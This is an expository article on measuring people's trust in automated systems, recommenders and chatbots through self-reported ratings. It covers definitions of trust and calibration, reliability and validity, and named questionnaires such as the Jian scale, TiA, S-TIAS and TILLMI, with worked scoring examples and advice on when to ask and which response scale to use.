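# Measuring human trust in automated and recommender systems with self-reported ratings

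## What a trust rating is meant to measure

A trust rating is a person's own report of how much they trust a system, chosen from a fixed set of answers. Researchers collect such ratings for autopilots, factory controllers, film recommenders, diagnostic software and chatbots. Usually, a person uses the system for a while, reads a statement such as "I can trust the system", and picks a number from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). The researcher averages the answers and treats the result as the amount of trust. Whether this is justified depends on what trust is and on what else can affect the answers.

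*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) describes a study of this kind, in which people without medical training used an AI system for detecting skin cancer. (XAI, or explainable AI, refers to systems that give some explanation of their output.) The researchers first tested what participants knew about AI and the warning signs of skin cancer, asked about their personal experience of cancer, and measured their general readiness to trust AI. They then described the system and gave participants a first trust questionnaire. During the prediction task, participants rated their trust in the system and how trustworthy it seemed, and estimated its accuracy. The researchers then compared these answers with the system's measured performance.

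Trust, trustworthiness and accuracy are worth asking about separately because a person's answers on the three can differ, and none of those answers determines what the person will do with the system's advice.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Most AI researchers now use the definition of trust from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of work on automation. The review defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent, either a machine or another person, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable, meaning they could lose by depending on the agent. Under this definition, trust is involved only when something is at stake. This is a problem for laboratory studies. For example, a participant who judges photographs of strangers' moles for a flat fee has little to lose from a wrong answer.

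Trustworthiness is how far a system deserves trust, and reliance is how far a person acts on its output. To separate trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour, Lee and See borrow a sequence from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. In this sequence, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. A user of the skin-cancer aid may believe that it has been right on most images so far. That belief leads the user to trust the aid, then to intend to follow its next piece of advice, and then perhaps to follow it. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it, because circumstances can prevent people from acting on their intentions. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Workload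 and the operator's confidence in their own skill also affect the choice.

A system's accuracy, a user's trust in it and the user's reliance on it can each change while the other two stay the same. Suppose an aid classifies 90 of every 100 moles correctly, and a user answers 6 out of 7 to "I can trust the system" and follows its advice on 80 of 100 images.

- A faulty software update cuts the aid's correct answers to 70 in 100. The user has not yet noticed any errors, still answers 6 and still follows 80 in 100. Trustworthiness has fallen, and nothing else has changed.
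- A friend tells the user about a bad experience with a similar product. The user's answer drops to 4, but no dermatologist is available and the user goes on following the aid as before. Trust has fallen alone.
- The clinic introduces a time limit of ten seconds per image, and consulting the aid takes fifteen. The user stops consulting it. Reliance has collapsed, although the aid is as good as it was and the user would still answer 6.

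Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, describe similar splits in research on AI advice. One person may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them, without assessing its advice, while another may trust a system little and still have to rely on it. For this reason Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, hold that a study which records only behaviour has not measured trust. Conversely, a high average trust rating is not evidence that people followed the system, let alone at the right moments.

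### What trust rests on

In a much-cited paper from management research, *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) name three grounds on which one party trusts another. Ability is the skill that gives the trusted party influence in a particular domain. Benevolence is how much that party seems to want to do good to the truster, apart from any profit. Integrity is adherence to principles that the truster finds acceptable. They give the example of an employee choosing a mentor. A mentor may know the profession thoroughly and have a spotless reputation but feel no attachment to the employee, who would then hesitate to confess a mistake. A kind mentor who does not know how the company works could seriously damage the employee's career.

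Mayer and colleagues state that these perceptions are not trust itself but help to produce it, together with the person's general propensity to trust. Predictability is not enough for trust either. A manager who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, which is why nobody confides in them. People can also cooperate without trust. For example, an employee may work smoothly with a distrusted colleague because a powerful superior would punish any betrayal.

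For a film recommender, ability is roughly how accurately it predicts what a person will enjoy. Benevolence is harder to apply to software, which has no wishes. Lee and See note that automation embodies its designers' intentions, so their grounds for trusting a machine are its performance (what it does), process (how it works) and purpose (why somebody built it). A recommender could perform well by predicting a viewer's tastes very accurately, yet still serve the studios' purposes by ranking films first because their studios had paid for the position.

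In *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, Gulati and Oliver (2026) argue that people trust chatbots largely because of their fluent language, human-like social cues, quick and consistent replies, and ease of use, none of which shows that the system serves the user's interests. They propose thinking of a chatbot as a skilled salesperson whose objectives are set by the deploying organisation. They base their argument on existing literature and report no new experiment, but they identify a confusion that matters for measurement, which is that the word "trust" covers both what users feel and what regulators want systems to deserve.

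*Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, a 2025 review of articles from two conferences on the ethics and fairness of AI, found that the field conflates measuring trust with measuring trustworthiness. One of the trustworthiness measures it lists is agreement between participants' answers and the AI's, which describes the participants' behaviour. Scharowski and colleagues point to a related problem in questionnaires. Some consist of statements about a system's capability and benevolence, and these measure perceived trustworthiness, a judgement about the system that may lead to trust, rather than trust itself. Assessing actual trustworthiness requires examining the system.

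The two founding definitions also differ. Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, which is closer to an intention than to an attitude. A user who would let the aid judge a friend's holiday photograph might not let it judge a mole of their own, even though their opinion of the aid is the same. The change in risk would affect the user's answer to a question about willingness, but ideally not their answer to one about attitude. The attitude definition is more useful for interpreting ratings because it separates the person's view of the system from the situation in which they use it.

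### Calibration

People can trust an automated system too much or too little. Lee and See open their review with accidents involving too much trust. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a malfunctioning navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, and pilots who trusted an autopilot failed to take over as it crashed their Airbus A320. In paper mills, by contrast, some operators trusted too little and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

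Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the system's trustworthiness. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds what the system can do, and "distrust" for trust that falls short of it. They add two finer properties, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much a person's trust differs between levels of capability. If one aid is right 95% of the time and another 60%, and users rate their trust in them at 5.2 and 5.0, resolution is poor. Specificity is how much trust depends on the particular function or moment. A user whose trust is highly specific might trust the aid on ordinary moles but not on rare cancers, or trust it less after an update. A single overall rating cannot measure any of these properties.

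Trust ratings and system performance are measured in different units, so nobody can say whether a 6 out of 7 is too high for an aid that is right 90% of the time. Researchers can instead vary the system's quality and see whether ratings change with it. They can also ask people to estimate the system's accuracy, as *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* does, because an estimate of 95% is too high if the true figure is 80%. But an accuracy estimate is a belief, and beliefs come before trust in Lee and See's scheme, so this more precise method measures something slightly different from trust.

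### Ratings of the system and ratings of its recommendations

Recommender systems also collect item ratings, which are easy to confuse with trust ratings. An item rating, such as four stars for a film, measures how much a viewer likes the film. A viewer may give a film two stars and think better of the recommender because it had predicted two stars, or may love a recommended film and still suspect that the site was pushing it.

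There is far more evidence about item ratings than about trust ratings. This type of recommender depends on item ratings, which users supply as they use the site and the site stores. One person may rate hundreds of films, and a researcher can later ask for some of the same ratings again. Trust ratings exist only when researchers design a study to collect them, and researchers seldom collect them more than once in a study. Of the 128 most cited articles in *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), 88 (about 69%) measured trust on a single occasion.

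Studies of film ratings are still somewhat informative about trust ratings, since in both cases a person turns an impression into a number. But a film stays the same, so if a viewer rates it differently six weeks later, either the viewer has changed or the ratings are inconsistent. A system may have made three bad errors in those six weeks, in which case a user's trust rating should fall.

### Reliability and validity

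Two properties decide whether a rating is any good as a measurement. Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that is not random error. In the simplest model, each rating X is the sum of a stable part T and a random error E unrelated to it, and

reliability = variance of T / variance of X.

If a group of users' ratings of the aid have a variance of 2.0, and random error contributes 0.5 of it, reliability is 1.5/2.0, or 0.75. Nobody can observe T directly, so researchers have to estimate reliability. One estimate is the test-retest correlation, which is the correlation between the same people's ratings of the same thing on two occasions. It equals the reliability if T has not changed in between and the errors on the two occasions are unrelated and have the same variance.

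Those conditions often fail over long intervals. Lee and See report that the Interpersonal Trust Scale, psychologist Julian Rotter's questionnaire about trust in other people, had an internal consistency of 0.76 and a test-retest correlation of 0.56 over seven months. Internal consistency measures how closely the answers to different questions go together. Some of the test-retest correlation's shortfall from 1 is random error, and some may be real change in the people, but we can't tell how much is due to each from the correlation alone.

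Validity is how far the evidence supports reading a rating as a measure of trust. A rating can give almost the same results each time without being a valid measure of trust. Suppose nurses rate a hospital's diagnostic aid every month and believe that the manager who bought it reads their answers. If those who fear the manager consistently answer 7 and the others consistently answer 4, the test-retest correlation would be close to 1, but the ratings would measure fear of the manager.

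A user may trust a chatbot because it writes well. If the user expects the chatbot to help, a trust rating of 6 is valid because it reflects the user's attitude. The trust is still badly calibrated, because that attitude doesn't match what the chatbot can do.

Rotter's scale is a more realistic example of the validity problem. It is meant to measure a general tendency to trust people, and it distinguishes people on that fairly well. One of its statements, quoted by Mayer and colleagues, is "Parents usually can be relied upon to keep their promises." A researcher who gave the scale to users of the skin-cancer aid and called the result trust in the aid would get consistent scores, but they would measure something other than trust in the aid. The studies that Lee and See review show that general and specific trust are not reliably related, even when the trust is between people. With machines,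 the gap can be surprisingly large. In one experiment they describe, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of the automation's failures in one condition, against 18.7% for the others.

### How self-report came into automation research

Questionnaires about trust between people existed long before anyone applied them to machines. In the 1970s and 1980s, the engineer Thomas Sheridan suggested that trust might affect how operators use automation, as it affects how they deal with each other. Bonnie Muir developed this suggestion into a theory in papers published in 1987 and 1994. She used the sociologist Bernard Barber's idea that trust consists of expectations, including that others are competent and will meet their responsibilities. She also drew on research on close relationships, in which trust rests first on predictability, then on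 dependability, and finally on faith.

Muir and Neville Moray tested the theory on a simulated milk pasteurisation plant and published the experiments in 1996 as *Trust in automation. Part II*. Participants ran the semi-automated plant and, after each session, rated their trust and the qualities that might underlie it. Their trust ratings depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Faith was the best predictor of overall trust at first, followed later by dependability and then predictability, the reverse of the order the theory predicted.

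That reversal has not held up well. In *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, Jieun Lee (2020) rebuilt the plant in new software and repeated the experiment with twelve male students, then ran a driving-simulator study and another pasteuriser study with engineering students. In general, dependability predicted trust best from start to finish. FORRT's public catalogue of replications lists the version published in 2021 as a failed replication, in the entry *Trust in automation. Part II*. The samples were small, and the later participants had lived with automation for three decades longer than the original ones, so it is hard to say which result is more general. The two sides disagree about what trust grows out of, but both measured it by asking people to rate it.

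Most studies that measure trust in AI now use questionnaires, though the exact share depends on which studies a reviewer includes. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate of 89%, which they credit to Ueno, Sawa and colleagues (2022), whose scoping review *Trust in Human-AI Interaction* also found that most of the work lacked an established model of trust and left out details of its methods. The share is lower in *A Systematic Literature Review of User Trust in AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), where 16 of 23 studies (about 70%) used a survey, alone or with interviews or focus groups. Excluding the three studies that had no participants raises the share to 80%, but two of the 16 surveys collected background details or design preferences, and excluding those lowers it again.

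Researchers often use self-reports to measure trust because trust is an attitude, which cannot be observed directly. Questionnaires also have practical advantages. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) notes that they are cheap, easy to give repeatedly, and better documented than the alternatives. Even researchers who study behaviour use them. Raees and Papangelis selected 22 experiments because they measured appropriate reliance objectively, and 20 of these also included subjective measures. But in 12 of the 16 surveys in the 2023 systematic review, researchers used only questions they had written themselves, and such questions have rarely been checked for reliability or validity.

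## Choosing a questionnaire and when to ask

Researchers can use existing questionnaires instead of writing their own questions. Kohn and colleagues found 30 questionnaires in a 2021 review of trust in automation, along with many single questions, according to *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025). These questionnaires differ in what they measure as trust. Some consist mostly of statements about how well a system works, while others also cover its developers' motives, the user's liking for it, or the time the user puts into it. One person can therefore score high on one questionnaire and middling on another for the same system on the same day.

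### Questionnaires for automated systems

The most widely used questionnaire began as a 1998 report for the US Air Force by Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*. Jian, Bisantz and Drury published it in a journal in 2000. Earlier researchers had not derived their questions from data or separated trust from distrust, according to *Towards an empirically determined scale of trust in computerized systems*. Jian and colleagues collected words that people connect with trust and distrust, grouped related words using cluster analysis, and wrote 12 statements from the groups.

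Five of the statements express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". The other seven express trust, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is dependable". People rate each statement from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). The researcher subtracts each distrust rating from 8, so that higher numbers always mean more trust, then averages all 12 numbers to get a score. Suppose a user of a skin-cancer aid rates the distrust statements 2, 2, 3, 3 and 1. Subtracting these from 8 gives 6, 6, 5, 5 and 7, which add up to 29. If the seven trust ratings add up to 31, the score is 60/12, or 5.0.

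One of the seven trust statements is "I am familiar with the system". If this user first answers 3 to it and a month later answers 7, changing no other answer, the score rises from 5.0 to 5.3 even though the user's opinion of the aid is the same. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, consider the familiarity statement irrelevant in experiments because the researcher already knows how much experience each participant has had. They also object that nobody has explained what it means for a machine to have integrity, and that the first four distrust statements all seem to measure the same thing. The last objection goes too far, because a user can be wary of an aid that often makes mistakes without thinking it deceptive, and this difference matters to anyone studying manipulation.

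The way Jian and colleagues built the questionnaire also has weaknesses. Experts who reviewed it for the HRI Scale Database, an online catalogue of questionnaires for research on human–robot interaction, found that it met 6 of 13 guidelines. Jian and colleagues tested single words but did not report how they turned them into statements, or whether they tested the statements. The reviewers also noticed that the groups of words behind the questionnaire seemed to match those for trust between people, not trust in machines.

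This questionnaire goes by several names, including Trust between People and Automation (TPA), the Trust in Automation Scale (TIAS) and the Trust in Automated Systems Survey, so it is simplest to call it the Jian scale. *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?* (Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, 2019) found that the scale's ratings skewed upwards. The version that Hoffman and colleagues reprint omits "The system is reliable" and has only 11 statements, so a researcher should take the wording from the original.

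Moritz Körber's Trust in Automation questionnaire (TiA), published in 2019, separates trust from the things that may cause it. People rate 19 statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Six statements are about the system's competence and reliability ("A system malfunction is likely"), and four are about whether the user can understand and predict it. Two are about the developers' intentions ("The developers take my well-being seriously"), two about the user's familiarity with similar systems, and three about the user's general readiness to trust automation. Only the remaining two are about trust itself: "I trust the system" and "I can rely on the system". The researcher reverses the scores for negative statements and averages each group separately.

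With these separate scores, a researcher can see, for example, that drivers rate an automated car as competent but doubt its manufacturer's motives. An average of all 19 answers would hide this difference. In the database's entry *Trust in Automation (TiA)*, the reviewers found that the questionnaire met 8 of the 13 guidelines. They noted that Körber added two statements after the analysis was complete, and judged that the statements do not capture his definition of trust, which, like that of Mayer and colleagues, is a willingness to be vulnerable. None of the statements describes a risk that users could say they would or wouldn't take.

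Hoffman and colleagues made an eight-statement questionnaire, often called the Trust Scale for Explainable AI, for AI systems that explain their output. They compared existing questionnaires and picked the statements that seemed to suit such systems. Most come from questions about confidence, predictability, reliability and efficiency that Cahour and Forzy developed with people learning to use cruise control. "I am wary of the [tool]" comes from the Jian scale. A statement that the tool can outperform a novice human comes from Schaefer's questionnaire about robots, in which people estimate what percentage of the time a robot will behave in a given way. "I like using the system for decision making" comes from a 25-statement questionnaire by Madsen and Gregor, which covers reliability, technical competence, understandability, faith and personal attachment.

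People answer the eight statements from 5 ("I agree strongly") to 1 ("I disagree strongly"). Some are hard to answer or interpret. One combines "The tool is very reliable" with a claim that the user can count on it to be correct all the time. A user whose tool is right 95% of the time might agree with the first part but not the second. Another statement is about efficiency, defined as working very quickly, so a faster computer could raise the trust score.

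*Human-Centered Evaluation of an LLM-Based Process Modeling Copilot* (2026) used an eight-question "Trust Scale for the AI Context" (TAI) to study a chatbot that draws diagrams of business processes. The paper lists the scale's eight topics, which match the eight statements of Hoffman and colleagues in order. The researchers converted the scores to percentages. If 1 becomes 0% and 5 becomes 100%, an average answer of 3.4 becomes 60%. Readers could easily mistake that figure for the share of users who trust the chatbot, or the share of its output that users believe.

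### Short forms and single questions

Rating the Jian scale's twelve statements interrupts a task, so researchers typically give the scale only at the end of a task or block of trials. Researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and two universities therefore made a three-statement version, the Short Trust in Automation Scale (S-TIAS), presented in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*. They first recruited 540 people in the United States for two online studies. Each person read a short description of someone using an AI application, such as a self-driving car or a virtual assistant that helps choose a mobile phone plan, and then completed the full Jian scale.

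The researchers compared the 12 statements on how closely each was related to the others and to people's stated intention to follow the system's recommendations. The three that most often did best were "I can trust the AI assistant", one about the user's confidence in the assistant, and one about its reliability. People rate these three from 1 to 7, and the short form's score is the average. The short form predicts intended reliance well, as expected, because the researchers chose its statements partly for their link with intended reliance. None of the three is about honesty or fairness.

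Many researchers use only one item, either a statement from a longer questionnaire, such as "I can trust the system", or a plain question, such as "Do you trust it?". Adams and colleagues paired that question with "Are you prepared to rely on it?" and left space for comments. Kohn and colleagues recommend taking short measures from tested questionnaires, because results from home-made questions are hard to compare between studies.

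A single question is also less reliable than an average of several. Suppose the answers to each statement have a stable variance of 1.5 between people and a random error variance of 1.0. One statement then has a reliability of 1.5/2.5, or 0.60. Averaging divides the error variance by the number of statements, so three statements have a reliability of 1.5/1.83, or 0.82, and twelve have 1.5/1.58, or 0.95. Going from one statement to three helps more than going from three to twelve. This calculation assumes the errors are unrelated. If a user in a bad mood marks everything down by a point, averaging will not remove that error.

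### Questionnaires for AI assistants

In *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models*, De Duro, Veltri and colleagues (2025) argue that questionnaires written for automation cannot fully capture trust in large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, because people hold conversations with chatbots but not with an autopilot. Their questionnaire, the Trust-In-LLMs Index (TILLMI), uses a distinction from research on co-workers between affective trust, which rests on emotional bonds and care, and cognitive trust, which rests on a reasoned judgement of competence and reliability. They wrote four statements for each kind of trust and tested them on simulated answers from OpenAI's GPT-4. They then gave the statements to 1,000 people in the United States and analysed the answers of the 521 who had used an LLM.

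De Duro and colleagues kept six statements, which people answer from 1 to 5. The statements form two groups of three, named "closeness with LLMs" and "reliance on LLMs". They dropped two other statements that did not belong clearly to either group. A typical statement in the second group is "I tend to trust more LLMs over other people". The name "reliance" is unfortunate, because the answers are opinions and do not show whether anyone acted on a model's output.

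Other statements are odd measures of trust. One in the closeness group is about how much time the user spends improving prompts, the instructions typed into the model. A programmer who rewrites prompts because the model keeps getting things wrong would get a higher trust score. Agreeing with another statement, "Despite trusting LLMs' results overall, the last word is always mine", also counts as trust, although it could equally express caution. De Duro and colleagues suspect that people responded mainly to its opening words.

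In *Talk2AI*, Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) gave the original eight statements to 770 Italian adults, then dropped the "last word" statement and combined the other seven into one score. A TILLMI score can therefore come from six statements in two groups or from seven in one. The statements in both versions are about LLMs in general, so a participant who has spent an hour with one chatbot is still rating the whole category. De Duro and colleagues suggest that researchers could put the name of a specific model into the statements.

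Lai, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China*, took more care over what the public means by trust. They began with 14 statements, tried them on 127 people and refined them using 68 interviews at a high school. After a survey of 934 adults, they kept ten statements, each rated on a five-point scale. The statements fall into three groups, covering what the AI can do, how it responds to people, and whether it gives explanations and sources that users can check. People interviewed also raised privacy, copyright and accountability, but the final questionnaire doesn't cover these, so a user could give a chatbot the highest score and still be unwilling to tell it anything private.

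### Whether a recommender serves the user or the seller

A film or shopping site has its own reasons for recommending one thing over another. Most questionnaires for automation barely cover these reasons, and user-experience questionnaires for recommenders are not much better. *A User-Centric Evaluation Framework for Recommender Systems* (Pu, Chen and Hu, 2011) presents ResQue, which has 32 questions, answered on a five-point scale, on 15 topics, including the accuracy and novelty of the recommendations and the user's intention to buy. Trust is a small part of it, with statements such as "The recommender can be trusted" and others about being confident of liking what it recommends. The statements about confidence don't measure trust in the site's motives, because a viewer can be confident of liking a film that the site is promoting for money.

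*Explaining the User Experience of Recommender Systems* (Knijnenburg et al., 2012) proposes a framework that links a recommender's features to how users perceive it, what they experience and what they do. In this framework, trust is mainly a characteristic of the user. Some questionnaire statements, such as "Technology never works", measure general trust in technology, and others concern privacy. The answers may help explain why two people react differently to the same recommender, but they are not ratings of the recommender itself.

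Researchers who study online shops have asked about motives more directly, because customers have to worry about whether a seller is honest as well as competent. *Developing and Validating Trust Measures for e-Commerce* (McKnight, Choudhury and Kacmar, 2002) includes statements about a legal-advice website's competence, benevolence and integrity, one of which describes the site as "interested in my well-being, not just its own". *Trust In and Adoption of Online Recommendation Agents* (Wang and Benbasat, 2005) adapts this approach to software that advises shoppers, with statements about whether the software puts the customer's interests first and gives unbiased recommendations.

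Similar statements now appear in studies of chatbots. *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (2025) surveyed Chinese middle-school students with the 12-statement Human-Computer Trust Scale, which includes "I believe that chatbots will act in my best interest". *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) measured trust in an assistant's competence partly with the statement that it "provides unbiased information" about the topic, although a competent assistant may be biased on purpose. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a study of chatbots that take the user's side, used the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, which has a response scale from 0 to 7. It scores moral trust and performance trust separately, so a user can rate a chatbot as capable but insincere.

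Statements about motives measure perceived trustworthiness, which Scharowski and colleagues distinguish from trust. They are still useful in a study of manipulation if the researcher reports them separately. The researcher also has to decide whose motives to ask about. A viewer may think well of the programmers who built a recommender, badly of the streaming company that runs it, and not at all about the studio that paid for a place in the list. Körber's statements about "the developers" cover only the programmers. A researcher can name the company instead, but the new statement needs its own testing.

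### Changing the wording or dropping statements

Most questionnaires for automation refer to "the system", and researchers routinely replace that phrase. The trust questions in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026) refer to an AI assistant and its help with a Reddit post. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) uses three of the 12 Jian statements, with "the responder" in place of "the system". People rated their agreement on a five-point scale, whereas Jian and colleagues used seven points from "not at all" to "extremely".

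Replacing "the system" with "the AI" in a questionnaire can change what people are rating. If the camera in a skin-cancer aid takes blurred pictures, a user may give "the system" a lower rating but not "the AI", since the AI performed as well as the bad pictures allowed. "The AI" may also bring to mind news stories and opinions about AI in general. The size of this effect is hard to guess, but a researcher can measure it by giving half of the participants the original wording and the other half the new wording.

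Changing the answer options makes comparison even harder. Strongly agreeing that one can trust a chatbot is not the same as trusting it extremely, so a researcher should not compare averages from an agreement scale with averages from the original Jian scale. Converting an average of 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 5 into 4.75 on a scale from 1 to 7 does not remove this difference in meaning.

Evidence that a questionnaire works does not automatically apply to an altered version. Larasati, De Liddo and Motta (2025), in *Human and AI Trust*, found that most researchers who adapt trust questionnaires for AI either do not test the new version or test it in only one way. They had experts review the 16 statements in their own questionnaire about medical AI and interviewed members of the public about how they understood the statements, then ran a survey with seven-point answers.

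Dropping statements from a questionnaire also reduces the range of topics it covers. Suppose a viewer finds a film recommender accurate but suspects that studios pay for places in the list. The viewer might answer the Jian scale as follows.

- To the distrust statements, the viewer answers 5 (deceptive), 5 (underhanded), 6 (suspicious), 4 (wary) and 2 (harmful). After reversal these add up to 18.
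- To the trust statements, the viewer answers 6 (confident), 5 (security), 3 (integrity), 6 (dependable), 6 (reliable), 5 (can trust) and 7 (familiar). These add up to 38.

The full score is 56/12, or 4.7. The same viewer scores 17/3, or 5.7, on the three S-TIAS statements alone, so the short form barely reflects the suspicion. In the CSIRO study, S-TIAS ratings fell when the description showed an assistant with less integrity, so responses to "I can trust the AI assistant" seem to reflect some concern about honesty. But those participants read about the assistant's conduct, whereas a viewer of a real site has to work out how the site behaves. A researcher who expects manipulation should keep the statements about deception and suspicion, even if that means asking them only once.

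### Asking before, after or during use

A rating given before use measures what people expect. The 540 people in the CSIRO studies read how the application behaved but never used it, so their ratings also measure expectations. Some questionnaire statements make no sense before use, such as Körber's "I was able to understand why things happened", which assumes the person has already used the system.

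An early rating also provides a baseline for later ratings. *Personalized to Persuade* asked two questions about the user's decision both before and after the conversation with the assistant, but asked the trust questions only afterwards. The results could therefore be used to compare trust between groups, but not to determine whether a given person's trust had risen or fallen.

After using a system, people can base their answers on experience. Hoffman and colleagues advise waiting until users have had considerable experience with a system, instead of asking right after it gives an explanation. They also criticise the questionnaires they reviewed for treating trust as a fixed state that researchers measure after the work is over. They recommend asking a few of the statements after individual recommendations or explanations, and the full questionnaire partway through and at the end. However,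 each interruption takes time and may make people think harder about trust than they otherwise would.

Repeated ratings can still miss a conversation's immediate effect on trust. Carrillo and colleagues held four weekly conversations with each participant and gave the TILLMI statements before each one. The second, third and fourth ratings therefore came a week after the previous conversation, when that effect might have faded, and no trust rating followed the last conversation.

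A single rating at the end of a session can hide changes in trust along the way. In an invented example, a user works with a skin-cancer aid for 40 minutes and repeatedly rates "I can trust the system" from 1 to 7. At minute 21 the aid makes an obvious error, and the researcher asks for ratings more often for a while.

| Minute | 0 | 10 | 20 | 22 | 24 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
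| Trust rating | 5 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The last rating is 6. A second user who never noticed the error and answered 6 every time would have the same last rating, so a single rating at the end of the study would not distinguish the two users.

The mean of the seven ratings is 33/7, or 4.7. This does show that something happened, but it exaggerates how long the low trust lasted, because two of the seven ratings come from the few minutes after the error. The area under the curve takes the spacing into account. The researcher plots the ratings against time, joins them with straight lines and measures the area beneath. For each pair of neighbouring ratings, this means multiplying the time between them by their average:

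area = 10 × 5.5 + 10 × 6 + 2 × 4 + 2 × 2.5 + 6 × 4 + 10 × 5.5 = 207.

Dividing the area by 40 minutes gives an average of 5.2 over the session. The second user has an area of 240 and an average of 6. Munjal Desai and colleagues used an area of this kind in *Impact of Robot Failures and Feedback on Real-Time Trust* (2013). In that study, people operating a robot repeatedly indicated whether their trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same.

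Calculating the area with a straight line between minutes 20 and 22 treats the decline in trust as steady, although trust probably dropped suddenly at minute 21. The area also doesn't show when the drop came, since the same ratings in reverse order, with the same gaps between them, have the same area. A researcher interested in recovery should report the lowest rating (2) and how long the user took to get back to 6 after that rating (at most 18 minutes). The latest rating probably predicts whether the user will follow the aid's next piece of advice better than any average does.

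In the table below, "after use" means after enough experience for the user to have formed an opinion.

| Purpose | Instrument | Statements and answers | When to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with earlier studies of automation | Jian scale, unaltered | 12, from 1 to 7 | After use |
| Find out why trust is high or low | Körber's TiA | 19, from 1 to 5, in six groups | After use |
| Study an AI system that explains its output | Questionnaire by Hoffman and colleagues | 8, from 1 to 5 | After use |
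| Follow trust through a session | S-TIAS, or one of its statements | 3 or 1, from 1 to 7 | At intervals and after errors |
| Measure attitudes to LLMs in general | TILLMI | 6, from 1 to 5, in two groups | Before use or between sessions |
| Measure lay people's trust in medical AI | Questionnaire by Larasati and colleagues | 16, from 1 to 7 | After use |
| Assess the whole experience of a recommender | ResQue | 32, from 1 to 5 | After use |
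| Find out whether users suspect a recommender of serving the seller | Jian distrust statements, plus statements on benevolence and integrity from research on online sellers | 5 from the Jian scale, from 1 to 7, plus the added ones | After use, with and without manipulated output |

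## Choosing a response scale and checking that ratings repeat

Most trust questionnaires offer five or seven answers to each statement, but a researcher writing new questions could offer anything from a single "like" button to a slider with a hundred positions. The choice matters if people can express the same opinion better on some scales than on others. A researcher also needs to know whether people would give the same answer if asked again. Survey researchers have studied both questions for decades, but there is little evidence about ratings of trust in automated systems. Studies of recommenders provide more detailed evidence, but about ratings of items, mostly films.

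### The same films on three scales

Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003), in *Is seeing believing?*, ran experiments on MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by researchers at the University of Minnesota. Users of the site had rated films from one to five stars. The researchers asked them to re-rate three sets of these films, each on a different scale:

- a binary scale, with thumbs up and thumbs down
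- a "no-zero" scale from −3 to +3, which leaves out 0 and so has six answers
- a half-star scale from 0.5 to 5, which has ten answers.

Cosley and colleagues concluded that people rate "fairly consistently across rating scales". The new ratings correlated well with the original stars on all three scales, though less strongly on the binary scale. Some of that weakness would appear even if viewers were perfectly consistent, because a thumbs up cannot distinguish a film the viewer adored from one that was all right. For example, if a viewer rates five films from one to five stars, then gives thumbs down to the films with one and two stars and thumbs up to the other three, the correlation between the two sets of ratings is only 0.87.

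Average ratings were higher on the binary and no-zero scales than on the original one. Neither has a neutral answer, so a viewer who would have given three stars has to choose a side, and apparently more viewers choose approval. A yes-or-no question such as "Do you trust the system?" may have the same positive bias. If 70% of users answer yes, some of them might have chosen the neutral 4 on a seven-point scale.

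Users liked the half-star scale best. *Explanations and Interface Variations*, a University of Michigan lecture on the experiment (Sami, 2009), reports that the site's predictions were also slightly more accurate on scales with more stars. This matters to a film site, which uses ratings to predict other ratings. A finer scale helps a researcher measure trust only if people can reliably tell its answers apart.

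### How much effort each scale takes

A finer scale might also require more effort from the people using it. In *Rating*, Sparling and Sen (2011) measured this with an online survey completed by 348 people. Each person used four scales in random order: a "like it" button (a unary scale, with only one answer), thumbs up or down, five stars, and a 100-point slider. They rated films on two of the scales and the helpfulness of product reviews on the other two. At the end, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they had liked using each scale.

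| Scale | Seconds per film | Seconds per review | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Like it" button | 3.12 | 13.59 | 2.78 |
| Thumbs | 3.91 | 15.47 | 3.48 |
| Five stars | 4.09 | 16.39 | 4.17 |
| Slider | 5.13 | 17.06 | 2.56 |

The slider took about a second longer per film than stars, but the difference in time between thumbs and stars was not statistically significant. The "like" button seemed faster partly because Sparling and Sen divided the time spent on a page by the number of items shown, and people clicked the button for only 39% of items, whereas they rated 74% with thumbs. A missing "like" may mean that the person disliked the film or never saw it.

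Rating time does not show how hard people are thinking, so the researchers also timed how long people took to click a button in the corner of the screen that slowly turned red. A slower click suggests that the rating task is taking more attention. People clicked fastest when using the "like it" scale, but click times for the other three scales did not differ reliably.

People also took longer to choose ratings in the middle of a scale than at its ends. Perhaps they more easily remember films they loved or hated, and have to think about the middling ones. If so, middling ratings should be harder to repeat.

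An extra second per answer adds twelve seconds to the Jian trust questionnaire, which has twelve statements. This hardly matters at the end of a session, but it could matter to a driver who has to answer every few minutes.

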